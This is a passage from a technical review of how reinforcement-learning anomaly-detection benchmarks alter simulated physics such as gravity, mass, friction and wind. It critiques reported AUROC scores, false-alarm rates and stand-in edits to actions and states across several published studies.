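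The pilot tests made the loss of return fairly even across parameters. On the four walkers, altered returns are 28% to 45% below nominal, although the physical changes range from at most 7% for gravity to 40% for Ant's power. Detection scores for these parameters are therefore compared at similar levels of harm. The losses after onset are larger than these figures because each altered trajectory begins with a nominal stretch of random length.

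Gravity between 9 and 11 lowered the cart-pole return by 19%, which is hard to explain from the equations because the push remains strong enough to control the pole throughout that range. The policy may have had little margin for error even in nominal conditions. Danesh and Fern trained one policy per environment, so repeating the test with several policies would show whether the loss is typical.

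### Fixed levels and held-out bands

Anyone can reproduce ODRL's four multiples without first running a policy. Lyu and colleagues say the levels cover both slight and serious shifts, but even the smallest shifts halve or double the parameter.

A fixed multiple can also have no effect. The foot in the earlier friction example would slide only at 0.1, so three of the four friction tasks would be almost identical to the nominal environment. If its gait needed 30 newtons of sideways force instead of 20, it would also slide at 0.5.

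A reader learns even less from labels such as "easy" and "hard". In ODRL, the medium level for Ant's legs can halve their size. For the robot hand, the easy level halves the bones of four fingers, and the hard level shrinks them to an eighth. A severity scale from 0 to 1 would have the same weakness unless its designer published the physical value for each setting.

Scaling a parameter by a power of 1.5 treats increases and decreases alike, since a power of 1 multiplies the parameter by 1.5 and a power of −1 divides it by 1.5. Zhang and colleagues draw the power at random between −1.5 and 1.5 for training. Their test powers run from 1.5 to 1.8 and from −1.8 to −1.5. These ranges begin where the training range ends, so a test body can differ only slightly from one seen in training. On Hopper with altered gravity, their method's return was only 4.2% lower outside the training range than inside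 it, and a competing method's was 8.6% lower.

The training range is also wider than the range the policy experiences. Zhang and colleagues use ten training tasks per environment. If they draw these independently, a new value from the same range has a 2 in 11 chance of being larger or smaller than all ten, so about 18% of the supposedly familiar test tasks would lie outside the span of the training tasks.

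Jeong and colleagues deliberately leave a gap between the training and test values. They choose 40 values with evenly spaced exponents from −2 to 2, train on the central 20, test on the ten most extreme, and leave out the ten in between. The heaviest training body is 1.52 times the nominal mass, and the heavy test bodies start at 1.95 times. The researchers scale inertia together with mass, which avoids the mismatch described in the previous section.

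Even with this gap, the task is not necessarily harder. The table shows returns averaged over the five methods that Jeong and colleagues compare with their own.

| Task | Return inside the training band | Return in the held-out band | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, friction | 524 | 351 | −33% |
| Hopper, mass | 520 | 441 | −15% |
| Walker, friction | 428 | 380 | −11% |
| Walker, mass | 313 | 325 | +4% |

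The same multiples reduced the return by a third in one row and caused no measurable loss in another. On the walker with altered mass, three of the five methods had higher returns outside the training band than inside it, although the differences are small compared with the variation between random seeds. These policies adapt to each new body, so a frozen policy might have lost more. Each average also combines very light and very heavy bodies, or slippery and sticky floors, so it could hide a large loss at one extreme.

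### Sizing a shift by lost reward

Nasvytis and colleagues chose the size of a shift by how much it reduced an agent's reward. They scaled noise to the standard deviation of each observed value and tried several magnitudes. For each magnitude, they trained a new agent with the noise until its reward levelled off, then compared its average reward over 50 episodes with that of an agent trained without noise. They used the labels light, medium and strong for the magnitudes that reduced reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%.

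Those percentages measure the loss that remains after retraining. In the earlier example, a policy's return falls from 900 to 500 on an altered body, where a specialist reaches 600. This procedure would record a loss of 33%, although the frozen policy lost 44%. The percentages also do not measure the harm done by the anomaly in the experiments, because the noise is present at constant strength throughout the episode and the anomaly changes how each noise value depends on earlier ones.

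An experimenter could run the frozen policy under increasingly large changes to a physics parameter and pick the sizes that produce the target losses. Changes to different parameters and bodies would then do comparable harm, as in Danesh and Fern's pilot tests, but with a stated target that others could check.

A target of 1% is difficult to hit. If a policy's return varies by 10% from episode to episode, the difference between two 50-episode averages has a standard error of 2%, twice the size of the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.5% would take about 800 episodes in each condition, or fewer if both conditions start from the same random seeds. There may also be no shift size that produces some targets. On the pendulum, for example, a small rise in the speed limit can reduce a policy's loss of return from severe to slight, with little in between.

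### Equal multiples and unequal changes

Multiplying each parameter by the same factor is simple, but the next state changes by very different amounts depending on the parameter. The table shows how much each parameter must increase to change the pole's new angular velocity by 0.01 rad/s in the cart-pole step worked out earlier.

| Parameter | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| Push force | 3.4% |
| Cart mass | 3.6% |
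| Pole half-length | 3.6% |
| Pole mass | about 135% |
| Gravity | about 160% |

Doubling gravity changes this step only as much as strengthening the push by 2.2%. A benchmark that doubles both parameters therefore includes one shift that is barely visible near upright and another that is immediately obvious. Which shift is easier to detect would differ for another body, such as a lander in flight.

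The same multiple also harms performance more in some environments than in others. In Danesh and Fern's results, a 13% cut in Hopper's motor power reduced the return by 40%, about as much as a 40% cut in Ant's power did (38%). Hopper balances on one leg and has less margin for error, while Ant can lose much of its thrust and still stand.

### A grid from no effect to collapse

A more informative design starts at the nominal value and moves the parameter in both directions until the policy collapses. If the experimenter reports the results for each size separately, a reader can then apply any of the selection rules above, such as looking only at the sizes where the policy failed.

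The spacing of the grid should follow the next state, since equal multiples do not. An experimenter can measure this before running any altered episodes. The first step is to record T steps of the nominal policy. At each recorded step, the experimenter copies the state into two simulators, one nominal and one altered, and applies the recorded action in both. Let Δᵢ(t) be the difference between the two results in the i-th state value, and σᵢ the typical error of the detector's model in that value on held-out nominal data. The size of the shift in units of model error is then

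z = √[ (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ (Δᵢ(t) / σᵢ)² ]

If the model's errors are Gaussian and independent, each step provides an average of z²/2 nats of evidence (D above). The ideal delays calculated for a shift of 0.1σ then apply to z = 0.1, whichever parameter caused the shift. These delays are approximate because the evidence varies from step to step and the altered policy soon reaches states that the nominal one did not visit.

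Suitable sizes would be z = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 in each direction. A computer can find the multiple of the parameter's default that matches each size by trial and error, using single simulator steps, which take little compute. For the step in the last table, if the model's error in angular velocity is 0.01 rad/s and the other state values are ignored, a shift of z = 1 is either a 3.4% stronger push or gravity at 2.6 times its default. Some parameters will never reach the larger sizes, for example when friction increases under a foot that already isn't slipping. The experimenter can stop those at a physically plausible limit and report that the change had no effect.

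The grid also needs a shift of size zero, where the experimenter marks an onset but changes nothing. Any detector should score 0.5 there. A higher value would mean that the detector's scores drift with time, which the matched comparison used by Mittag and colleagues corrects for. At the other end of the grid, the experimenter needs a fixed definition of collapse, such as a normalised score of 0 in ODRL, which means that the policy does no better than random actions.

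For each size, the report should give:

- the physical value and z
- the return lost after onset, with its uncertainty
- the AUROC for that size alone
- the alarm rate and detection delay, at a threshold set beforehand on nominal episodes

Testing five parameters at 14 sizes each, with ten trained policies and 100 episodes per combination, takes 70,000 altered episodes for one body. That is about four times the 18,000 trajectories Danesh and Fern recorded per environment, 10,000 of which were nominal. An experimenter who can't run that many episodes could use fewer policies or drop sizes from the flat parts of the curves.

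The measure z depends on the model, so the same heavier leg counts as a larger shift for a more accurate detector. Researchers can therefore compare results across studies only if the studies also report the physical values. Because z is an average over steps, it can also hide a change that acts rarely. For friction, the share of steps on which the next state differs at all would also be useful.

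z does not measure harm either, as the slightly weak motor showed. The closest evidence on how the two relate comes from Jeong and colleagues, who tested whether disagreement among their learned dynamics models tracks how far a policy falls short of an expert. Across 30 Hopper tasks with different friction, the rank correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.05 for their other candidate, the distance of a task's learned code from the centre of the training tasks. Disagreement between models is a different quantity from z, and a correlation of 0.40 is too weak to predict the loss on any one body, so the experimenter still has to measure the lost return at every shift size.

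## Detection experiments in which a physics parameter is changed

In a detection experiment with altered physics, the experimenter can change the simulator before the episode begins or partway through it. The detector can score the policy's uncertainty about the current state or the error in predicting the next state.

### Whole episodes with altered physics

In the simplest design, the experimenter keeps the parameter at its new value for the whole episode and compares anomaly scores from altered and nominal episodes. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested three detectors this way on the versions of cart-pole and pendulum in which their agent failed. All three measure the uncertainty of the agent's own network, which for cart-pole estimates the return of each action. MC Dropout and MC DropConnect pass a state through the network several times with random parts switched off, while the ensemble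 passes it through several separately initialised networks. The score is the standard deviation of the outputs.

None of these scores depends on the next state. A state that is ordinary under nominal physics gets the same low score under ten times the gravity, so the score can rise only after the altered physics has brought the body into an unfamiliar state.

With a pole four times as long, the agent reaches unfamiliar states almost at once. In the cart-pole step worked out earlier, one push gives the cart a velocity of 0.195 m/s and the pole an angular velocity of −0.286 rad/s. With the longer pole, the cart gains the same velocity but the pole gets only −0.072 rad/s, a combination the agent would rarely have met in training. In Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's plot for this version, the ensemble's uncertainty is above its alarm threshold from the initial steps, whereas in the nominal environment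 it almost always stays below.

The pendulum can reach fewer unfamiliar states, because its state contains only an angle and a speed, the simulator clips the speed, and the agent meets a wide range of both while it learns to swing up. This may be why no detector scored above 0.73 on it. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that the learning algorithm also matters, since their pendulum agents used a different one, but they call for more experiments to confirm this.

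The table shows the altered version on which each detector achieved its highest score, with the mean of the five trials on that version.

| Task | Detector | Altered version | Best of five trials | Mean of five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | MC Dropout | Push force × 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Cart-pole | MC DropConnect | Gravity × 8 | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| Cart-pole | Ensemble | Pole length × 4 | 0.993 | 0.883 |
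| Pendulum | MC Dropout | Gravity × 5 | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Pendulum | MC DropConnect | Rod length × 5 | 0.726 | 0.636 |
| Pendulum | Ensemble | Rod length × 0.1 | 0.619 | 0.602 |

The paper's main results list only the best scores, and its appendix gives the individual trials. The ensemble's best score was 0.993, while its other four trials on the same version scored between 0.826 and 0.870. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so listing the best score favours detectors whose scores vary more. MC DropConnect's standard deviation on the gravity version was 0.112, so listing the best of five trials would by itself raise its score by about 0.13 on average.

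Choosing which versions to report adds a further bias. If a detector's true AUROC were 0.70 on each of 50 altered versions, and single-trial scores had a standard deviation of 0.06, the highest of the 250 scores would be about 0.87. The means in the table correct for choosing the best trial, but they may still be too high, because those versions were chosen on the basis of a lucky trial. A fair estimate would need new trials on the chosen versions.

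No method is clearly best on cart-pole when mean scores are compared instead of best scores. On the longer pole, the ensemble averaged 0.883 and MC DropConnect 0.880, each with a standard error of at least 0.03. MC Dropout's best average was much lower, at 0.712, but it came from a different version of cart-pole.

Failure also shortens the episodes with altered physics. A cart-pole agent that drops the pole after 30 steps contributes only early steps, while its nominal episodes run much longer. If an experimenter pools all the steps, any score that is higher at the start of every episode will appear to detect the change.

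### Uncertainty in PPO agents

Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, applied similar detectors to four MuJoCo bodies: HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker2d and Swimmer, a chain of links that moves through a fluid. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a policy network together with a value network, which predicts the discounted return from each state. The researchers ran four versions of each network and measured the spread of the predicted returns, which they call value uncertainty, and the spread of the proposed actions, which they call policy uncertainty.

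Their preferred method, Masksembles, uses four fixed masks, each of which switches off part of the network. The four resulting sub-networks share some weights, which makes the method a compromise between the endless random variations of MC Dropout and the separate networks of an ensemble.

To alter the physics, Bykovets and colleagues drew a random set of changes for each run:

- gravity between 0.5 and 4 m/s², which is 5% to 41% of normal
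- wind of up to 1 m/s
- a friction coefficient between 0.1 and 50
- body parts enlarged by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5

Some of these changes may have had no effect. If the friction values were uniform draws, 98% of them were above 1.0, and extra friction has almost no effect on a foot that already isn't slipping. Wind in MuJoCo acts only through the density and viscosity of the surrounding medium, which are zero by default. Swimmer moves in a dense fluid, but wind would not affect the other three bodies unless the researchers also changed those defaults. Each run could combine several changes, so we can't tell from the scores which parameter a detector responded to.

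The table gives the AUROC for value uncertainty, followed by the agent's average return in the nominal environment.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO agent | no score; 3,057 | no score; 5,190 | no score; 2,959 | no score; 179 |
| Masksembles | 0.76; 2,674 | 0.82; 4,885 | 0.76; 2,328 | 0.88; 151 |
| MC Dropout | 0.40; 2,015 | 0.31; 2,471 | 0.40; 657 | 0.87; 78 |
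| MC DropConnect | 0.74; 652 | 0.54; 1,611 | 0.65; 859 | 0.62; 49 |
| Ensemble | 0.74; 713 | 0.17; 989 | 0.97; 129 | 0.93; 26 |

The highest AUROC in the table, 0.97, came from the ensemble agent on Walker2d. That agent's return was only 129, against 2,959 for the ordinary agent. Bykovets and colleagues explain that the ensemble agent's nominal data hardly varied, so any other data was easy to distinguish from it. This kind of detector is part of the agent, so its AUROC means little without the agent's return. Masksembles is the only method in the table that kept most of the ordinary agent's return and also scored above 0.7 on all four bodies.

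On Ant, the ensemble's 0.17 means that its uncertainty was usually lower in the altered environment than in the nominal one, so most of its alarms would be false.

In Ant, value uncertainty also rises when the body leaves the floor, including at the start of every episode, when the simulator drops it into place. Weak gravity keeps the body in the air longer, so the detector may be responding to time in the air. It could then raise an alarm at an ordinary jump and miss a gravity change while the feet stay on the ground.

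The researchers removed the first ten states of each episode because some effects of the altered physics appeared only after the agent began to act, so those states might look normal. Removing them makes the test easier. If those ten states were indistinguishable from nominal ones and the rest of a 100-step run had an AUROC of 0.80, including them would lower the AUROC to 0.77. For a walker that falls after 30 steps, it would drop to 0.70. The removed states also include the first moments after the change, when an alarm could do the most to prevent a fall.

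The main text describes 50 random configurations of 100 steps each, but the appendix describes five configurations with runs of up to 500 steps. With only five configurations, each score would depend heavily on a few sampled sets of physics parameters, no matter how many states the runs contained.

### A random onset on seven bodies

Danesh and Fern made their changes partway through the episode. They trained one policy for each of seven bodies and recorded 10,000 nominal trajectories per body. They then recorded 1,000 trajectories for each of eight anomaly types. In each of these trajectories, the anomaly began at a random time step and the run then continued to its end.

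Four of the anomaly types corrupt the sensors through noise, shutdown, wrong calibration or gradual drift. The other four change the dynamics by altering gravity or the body's properties (such as link length or motor power), or by adding wind from either side, which Danesh and Fern simulated by editing the actions. Haider and colleagues' remark, quoted earlier, that this benchmark consists only of observation noise is therefore wrong about the four types that change the dynamics.

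The main detector is a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), with one network for each value in the state vector. Given a random number between 0 and 1, an implicit quantile network outputs the value that the next observation should fall below with that probability, so sampling several random numbers gives a distribution of forecasts. The recurrent version also keeps a memory of the episode so far. Five RIQNs with eight samples each produce 40 forecasts, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between these forecasts and the observation.

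Danesh and Fern compared RIQN with three simpler predictors: a variant that averages its samples at each step, a recurrent network that outputs a single forecast, and a random forest. They calculated the AUROC within each trajectory and averaged the results. They raised alarms with CUSUM, using a threshold of 0.01 and a slack of 0.0018.

The table averages the results over the four predictors. Its last column gives the delay that would result if alarms occurred at random on the same share of steps as the false alarms.

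| Body | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, dynamics changes | False alarms, share of steps | Delay, dynamics changes (steps) | Delay with random alarms (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.95 | 0.83 | 11% | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Cart-pole | 0.93 | 0.81 | 18% | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 | 0.80 | 10% | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Ant | 0.96 | 0.77 | 12% | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.81 | 12% | 6.8 | 8.3 |
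| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Walker2D | 0.93 | 0.81 | 15% | 5.3 | 6.7 |

For every body in the benchmark, the detectors scored between 0.12 and 0.19 lower on dynamics changes than on sensor faults. On six of the seven bodies, each of the four dynamics changes also reduced the return more than any sensor fault did. On HalfCheetah, the losses from the two types of anomaly overlapped.

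Most of the sensor faults alter the observation immediately. If a calibration error multiplies a reading by 2, the recorded motion makes a physically impossible jump. A dynamics change alters only how the state develops, so the first differences are small. Sensor drift also starts small, and forecasting 10 or 20 steps ahead made it much easier to detect. For dynamics changes, forecasting one step ahead worked slightly better. Danesh and Fern suggest this is because their dynamics changes act suddenly.

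False alarms are much of the reason the delays are as short as five to eight steps. A detector that raises alarms at random on 12% of steps will, on average, raise one about eight steps after any onset. On cart-pole, the real detectors were slower on average than random alarms would have been. This comparison is approximate because CUSUM's alarms come in clusters, which lengthens the wait between them. Only RIQN did better than random alarms. On Ant, its delay was 2.6 steps with false alarms on 7% of steps, a rate at which random alarms would have taken about 14 steps.

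Danesh and Fern consider these false alarm rates far too high for practical use and call for an improvement of orders of magnitude. At a rate of 12%, a detector would raise an alarm on 120 steps of a nominal 1,000-step run. They used only one pair of CUSUM settings, and a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but lengthened the delays. The delay figures therefore don't show how quickly the detectors would react at a false alarm rate an operator could accept.

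Some of the printed numbers are inconsistent. The benchmark has four types of sensor fault and four types of dynamics change, so RIQN's overall average should be midway between its averages for the two kinds. On six of the bodies, the overall average printed elsewhere in the paper is 0.03 to 0.05 below this midpoint. The random forest was the worst detector of sensor faults on six bodies but scored 0.996 on Walker2D, where RIQN scored only 0.74. That row may have been printed in reverse order. These discrepancies are smaller than the gap between sensor faults and dynamics changes, but large enough to make any close ranking of the predictors doubtful.

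### The loss on Ant

When Danesh and Fern raised gravity from 9.8 to at most 10.5, an increase of up to about 7%, Ant's average return fell 41%, from 3,297 to 1,955. If they drew the values uniformly, the average increase was 3.6%. These returns include the steps before gravity changed. If the change was equally likely to come at any step and Ant earned reward at a steady rate under normal gravity, half of the average episode came before the change, so Ant lost about 81% of the reward it would otherwise have earned afterward.

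This loss is larger than the equations of motion would lead one to expect. With 7% more gravity, the legs need roughly 7% more torque to hold the same pose, and four-legged bodies are hard to tip over. Cutting the motor power from 2.5 to 1.5 instead, which removes 40% of the torque, lowered the return slightly less, to 2,051.

The policy may have been unusually fragile. A policy trained for speed may push its motors to their limits, leaving no spare capacity. Danesh and Fern trained only one policy per body, so they cannot tell whether a result reflects Ant itself or chance in one training run. If Ant often fell, episodes would probably end early and lose the remaining reward, but they say they chose their changes to avoid early failures.

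The pilot tests could explain why different anomalies produced similar losses, but not how such a small change in gravity did so much harm.

Another possibility is that the experiment applied the changes incorrectly. All four sensor faults reduced Ant's return to between 2,172 and 2,195, a spread of only 1%, although noise, shutdown, miscalibration and drift are very different. The similar losses could come from something that every altered run shared, such as a disturbance to the body at the moment of the switch or a shorter run than in the nominal condition. On Walker2D, the two winds produced the same average, 1,458.4, over 1,000 trajectories each, which may be a copying mistake.

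Haider and colleagues reran the sensor half of the benchmark with their own policies, which provides some evidence for a common cause. The table compares average returns on Ant.

| Condition | Danesh and Fern | Haider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 3,297 | 3,293 |
| Noise | 2,172 | 1,882 |
| Sensor shutdown | 2,195 | 1,863 |
| Calibration failure | 2,190 | 2,221 |
| Sensor drift | 2,186 | 3,173 |

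In the rerun, drift reduced Ant's return by only 4%, compared with 34% in the original, and the losses from the four faults differed widely. Drift reduced HalfCheetah's return by less than 1%, compared with 29% in the original. Haider and colleagues write that they could not reproduce the original results. Their version of the drift may have been weaker, which could also explain the difference.

They did not rerun the gravity changes, and neither did any of the later detection studies described here, so the loss on Ant has not been replicated. A direct check would be to run the trained policy with gravity at 9.8, 10.15 and 10.5 from the first step, then repeat the mid-episode switch with gravity left at 9.8. If the return also fell after a switch that changed nothing, the procedure would be the cause, not the gravity.

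### PEDM on four MuJoCo tasks

Haider and colleagues built their own tests of altered dynamics for the paper that introduced PEDM. They used Cartpole, HalfCheetah, Reacher and Pusher, four MuJoCo tasks from earlier work on learned dynamics models. Some of these differ from the versions described above. Reacher's action has seven values, so it is not Gymnasium's two-dimensional arm, and Cartpole accepts a push of any strength.

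For each task they trained an agent with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They then applied one of five disturbances at a time:

- a factor that multiplies the mass of every body part
- a factor that multiplies the policy's actions
- a constant added to the actions
- random noise added to the actions
- a constant outside force on the pole in Cartpole, the front foot in HalfCheetah, or the forearm in Reacher and Pusher

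Of the disturbance types tested, only the mass factor changes a physics parameter. Each disturbance began at a random step and lasted until the end of the episode, and each type was tested over 100 episodes. The minor version changed the original value by 1%, and the severe version by up to 100%. These sizes were chosen so that the policy performed visibly worse without failing completely.

The comparison detectors include KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest neighbours in the nominal data, and LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts the next state. A plus sign marks versions that also receive the actions. RIQN is Danesh and Fern's detector. Each table cell gives the average AUROC over the five disturbances, first for the minor versions and then for the severe ones.

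| Detector | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.27; 0.49 | 0.50; 0.92 | 0.44; 0.80 | 0.60; 0.78 |
| KNN+ | 0.29; 0.65 | 0.50; 0.93 | 0.44; 0.81 | 0.55; 0.76 |
| LSTM+ | 0.30; 0.64 | 0.50; 0.84 | 0.27; 0.68 | 0.31; 0.57 |
| RIQN | 0.46; 0.55 | 0.47; 0.67 | 0.25; 0.42 | 0.40; 0.46 |
| PEDM | 0.55; 0.96 | 0.53; 0.93 | 0.58; 0.85 | 0.47; 0.90 |

PEDM was the best or joint best detector of severe disturbances on all four tasks. Its lead was largest on Cartpole, where the policy corrected even strong disturbances and lost only 2% of its return. The states therefore stayed similar to those seen in training, which makes detectors such as KNN fail, but the outcome of each push still differed from PEDM's prediction. On HalfCheetah, where the return fell by 15%, KNN+ matched PEDM.

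The paper gives no separate score for the mass factor, but the averages imply a minimum. If PEDM had detected the other four disturbances perfectly on Cartpole, its average of 0.96 would require a score of 0.80 for mass. The corresponding minimum is 0.65 on HalfCheetah, 0.50 on Reacher and 0.25 on Pusher. PEDM could therefore have done no better than chance at detecting the heavier arm on Reacher and still averaged 0.90. The results are good evidence that PEDM detects altered dynamics in general, but weak evidence that it detects a change in mass, and they provide no evidence about friction, gravity or link length.

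Haider and colleagues also tested a version of PEDM that ignores the observed next state and uses only the variance among its 1,000 predictions. This version scored 0.49 on Cartpole and 0.48 on Reacher, no better than guessing, while the usual score reached 0.96 and 0.89. The difference suggests that a detector gains a great deal from checking what happened after the action. Haider and colleagues suspect that the five networks make similar, overconfident mistakes in unusual states. The variance score resembles the uncertainty measures that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, and Bykovets and colleagues, took from their agents.

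RIQN scored poorly, but it might do much better with more training data. Danesh and Fern had 10,000 nominal trajectories for training, whereas Haider and colleagues trained their prediction models on 45 episodes. A recurrent network that models each state value separately probably needs more data than that, so the comparison shows which detector works better with little data.

Two rules for setting the alarm threshold were compared by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of shifted steps that raise an alarm). About half of the steps in these tests are shifted, so a detector that raises an alarm on every step has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. With the highest nominal score as the threshold, PEDM had an F1 of 0.60 on HalfCheetah and 0.92 on Cartpole. With the average nominal score as the threshold, it had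 0.83 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Cartpole. Under each rule, PEDM therefore had a lower F1 than a permanent alarm on at least one of the four tasks, although its AUROCs were 0.85 or higher.

### Comparing steps from the same episode

The results for minor disturbances reveal a problem with this design. A 1% change barely affects the motion, so a detector that cannot detect it should score close to 0.5, but several comparison detectors scored below 0.3 on Cartpole. Haider and colleagues explain that the robot moves to a stable position at the beginning of the episode, then stays there. This short opening phase is rare in the nominal data, so density-based detectors give it high anomaly scores. The phase usually comes before the onset, so these high scores fall on steps labelled nominal.

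On Pusher, RIQN scored 0.25 for the nearly harmless disturbances and 0.42 for the severe ones, so it did respond to the severe disturbances. Its severe score was still worse than guessing because the pattern of the episode hid the response. PEDM's scores for the nearly harmless disturbances were much closer to 0.5, between 0.47 and 0.58, which makes its severe results easier to trust.

Scores can also drift in the opposite direction. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* describes learned models whose errors grow later in the episode, especially near contacts or the end of the run. When the researchers ran fifteen detectors on clean episodes and labelled the steps after an imaginary onset as shifted, eight appeared to detect a shift. The matched comparison with clean runs described earlier removed this false effect.

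The choice of comparison also changed how much detectors appeared to gain from using the action. With steps from the same episode and only one policy, detectors that used the action beat those that used only states by 0.09 in AUROC. With matched steps and ten policies per environment, the advantage shrank to 0.010. The advantage may be small because a frozen policy without random noise always takes the same action in the same state, so a model can learn the action's effect from the state alone. Part of PEDM's lead over detectors that ignore actions could therefore come from the design of the test. However, the 2026 experiments shared only HalfCheetah with PEDM's original tests and mixed sensor, motor and dynamics faults, so they don't show how large that part was.

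Danesh and Fern's results have the same weakness, because their AUROC compares steps before and after the onset in the same trajectory. Drift could have raised or lowered both their sensor and dynamics scores, but it would probably affect them alike, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Later studies have kept this design. *DEEDEE*, for example, tests its detector on Cartpole, Reacher and Pusher with 100 episodes, one onset in each, and labels every transition before the onset as nominal. Applying the correction to such a test would require one more clean run per episode.

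## Stand-in changes to actions and states

Several detection tests are described as changes in wind, mass or friction but do not change any physics parameter. Instead, the experimenter edits the policy's actions before the simulator receives them, or edits the body's state between steps. These edits, called stand-in changes here, are convenient because the same few lines of code work on many tasks, including tasks where the simulator gives no access to masses or friction coefficients. A detection score on a stand-in change applies to the real fault only if both produce nearly the same next states.

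| Source | What the experimenters edit | What they say it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | Replace some left or right actions, or add a value to the action | Wind |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Add noise to every state value before each step | Unpredictable changes in the physics |
| Mittag and colleagues | Multiply every change in the state by a constant | A sudden change in mass, friction or actuator gain |
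| Mittag and colleagues | Raise that multiplier gradually | Lubricant loss or stiffening joints |
| Mittag and colleagues | Apply the multiplier only when the policy picks one particular action | Dynamics that change for one action |
| Mittag and colleagues | Repeat an old action in place of the policy's choice | A stuck actuator |

The labels can be misleading. Danesh and Fern define their dynamics anomalies as changes to the simulator's physical parameters, but include wind among them. In a second-hand account, Nasvytis and colleagues say that PEDM was tested with changes in gravity or a constant factor on the velocity of all body parts, but the list of disturbances given earlier has a factor on mass and no change in gravity.

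### Edited actions

Multiplying every action by a constant is the most faithful stand-in, because a simple motor's force is proportional to its command. Multiplying the command by 0.6 has the same effect on the motion as cutting the motor's strength to 60%.

Whether scaling the action matches weakening the motor depends on a few details of the code. Many simulators clip commands to a range such as −1 to 1, so the experimenter has to clip first and scale second. If the policy outputs 1.8 and the experimenter halves it before clipping, the motor receives 0.9, but a motor at half strength would have delivered 0.5. Many tasks also subtract a penalty for large actions from the reward. Scaling down the command lowers that penalty, so the return can differ even when the motion is identical.

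Some robots use position control, in which the command is a target angle and the motor pulls towards it. Suppose the motor produces 50 newton-metres per radian of error, the joint is at 0.2 rad and the target is 0.4 rad. The motor then produces 10 newton-metres, or 5 at half strength. Halving the command instead moves the target to 0.2 rad, where the joint already is, so the torque drops to zero.

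Which action is recorded matters even more for a detector such as PEDM. If the log contains the scaled action, the model correctly predicts the effect of the weakened command, and the residual stays at its nominal level. The log therefore has to contain the action the policy output. Mittag and colleagues record that action and store the executed one separately.

To imitate wind on tasks with discrete actions, Danesh and Fern changed some of the pushes in one direction to "do nothing" (66% on cart-pole and Acrobot, 50% on LunarLander) and strengthened the pushes in the other. Real wind acts on every step, but this edit acts only when the policy chooses a sideways action, so it would not affect a lander descending on its main engine alone.

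The edit also concentrates the disturbance in some of the steps. Suppose a cart-pole policy pushes left and right equally often and 66% of the left pushes vanish (the standard task would need an extra "do nothing" action for this). Ignoring the reinforced pushes, the average force on the cart changes by 3.3 newtons. A steady wind of 3.3 newtons on the cart would change the pole's new angular velocity by about 0.10 rad/s on every step. The missing pushes change it by 0.29 rad/s on a third of the steps and have no direct effect on the others. The average squared change is three times as large for the missing pushes, so a detector that uses squared errors should detect them more easily than the wind.

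For the walking bodies, Danesh and Fern added a value to the action, which is closer to a badly calibrated motor than to wind. The added value changes the torques at the joints, which push one part of the body against another. While the body is in the air, these torques can't change its overall horizontal speed, but wind can. When a foot is on the floor, the extra torque does push the body along, in a direction that depends on its pose.

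### Scaled state increments

Mittag and colleagues edit the state directly. Their simulator computes a normal step, and they then multiply the change in the state, called the increment, by a factor c and write the result back before the policy acts again:

s(t+1) = s(t) + c [ f(s(t), a(t)) − s(t) ]

The factor is 1 plus 1.5 times the severity, which they set between 0 and 1, so it can reach 2.5. They describe this as simulating an abrupt change in effective mass, friction or actuator gain.

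Scaling the state increment does not, in general, reproduce a change in motor strength, friction or mass. A weaker or stronger motor changes only the part of the motion that the motor causes. Lower friction matters only near slipping, but a scaled increment affects every step on which anything moves. A heavier body responds less to its motors but falls just as fast as before. For example, suppose a lander's engine accelerates it upwards at 15 m/s² while gravity pulls it down at 10 m/s². The lander gains 0.10 m/s of upward velocity in a fiftieth of a second. At twice the mass, the engine supplies only 7.5 m/s², so the lander loses 0.05 m/s instead, and multiplying the original gain by a positive factor cannot produce that loss.

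At least on cart-pole, scaled increments exactly reproduce one change, a longer time step. Each increment is proportional to the time step, so scaling the increments by 2.2 is the same as raising the time step from 0.02 to 0.044 seconds. The policy then acts less than half as often as it did in training. This is reasonable to test, since real controllers do run late, but it isn't a change in the body.

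The state noise that Nasvytis and colleagues use has a related problem. A gust of wind changes a body's velocity, which then changes its position. They add noise to every state value, so the body's position can change without a velocity that would explain it.

### A falling body

The effect on detection is easiest to see in free fall. Suppose a body is falling at 1 m/s under gravity of 10 m/s². In each 0.02-second step, the simulator updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to move the body.

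| Change | Change in velocity (m/s) | Change in height (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.200 | −0.0240 |
| Mass × 2.2 | −0.200 | −0.0240 |
| Gravity × 2.2 | −0.440 | −0.0288 |
| Every increment × 2.2 | −0.440 | −0.0528 |

The heavier body falls exactly as the nominal one does, so no detector could find the change in mass until an engine fires or a leg touches the ground. The stand-in, by contrast, produces a large residual immediately.

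Stronger gravity is a fairer comparison because it changes the velocity by the same amount as the stand-in, but the resulting heights differ. With stronger gravity, the body falls 0.0288 metres, which matches its new speed of 1.44 m/s. With scaled increments, it falls 0.0528 metres, as though it were moving at 2.64 m/s. This mismatch can be the most noticeable part of the change, because the link between speed and distance is the same in every nominal step and a dynamics model learns it very accurately.

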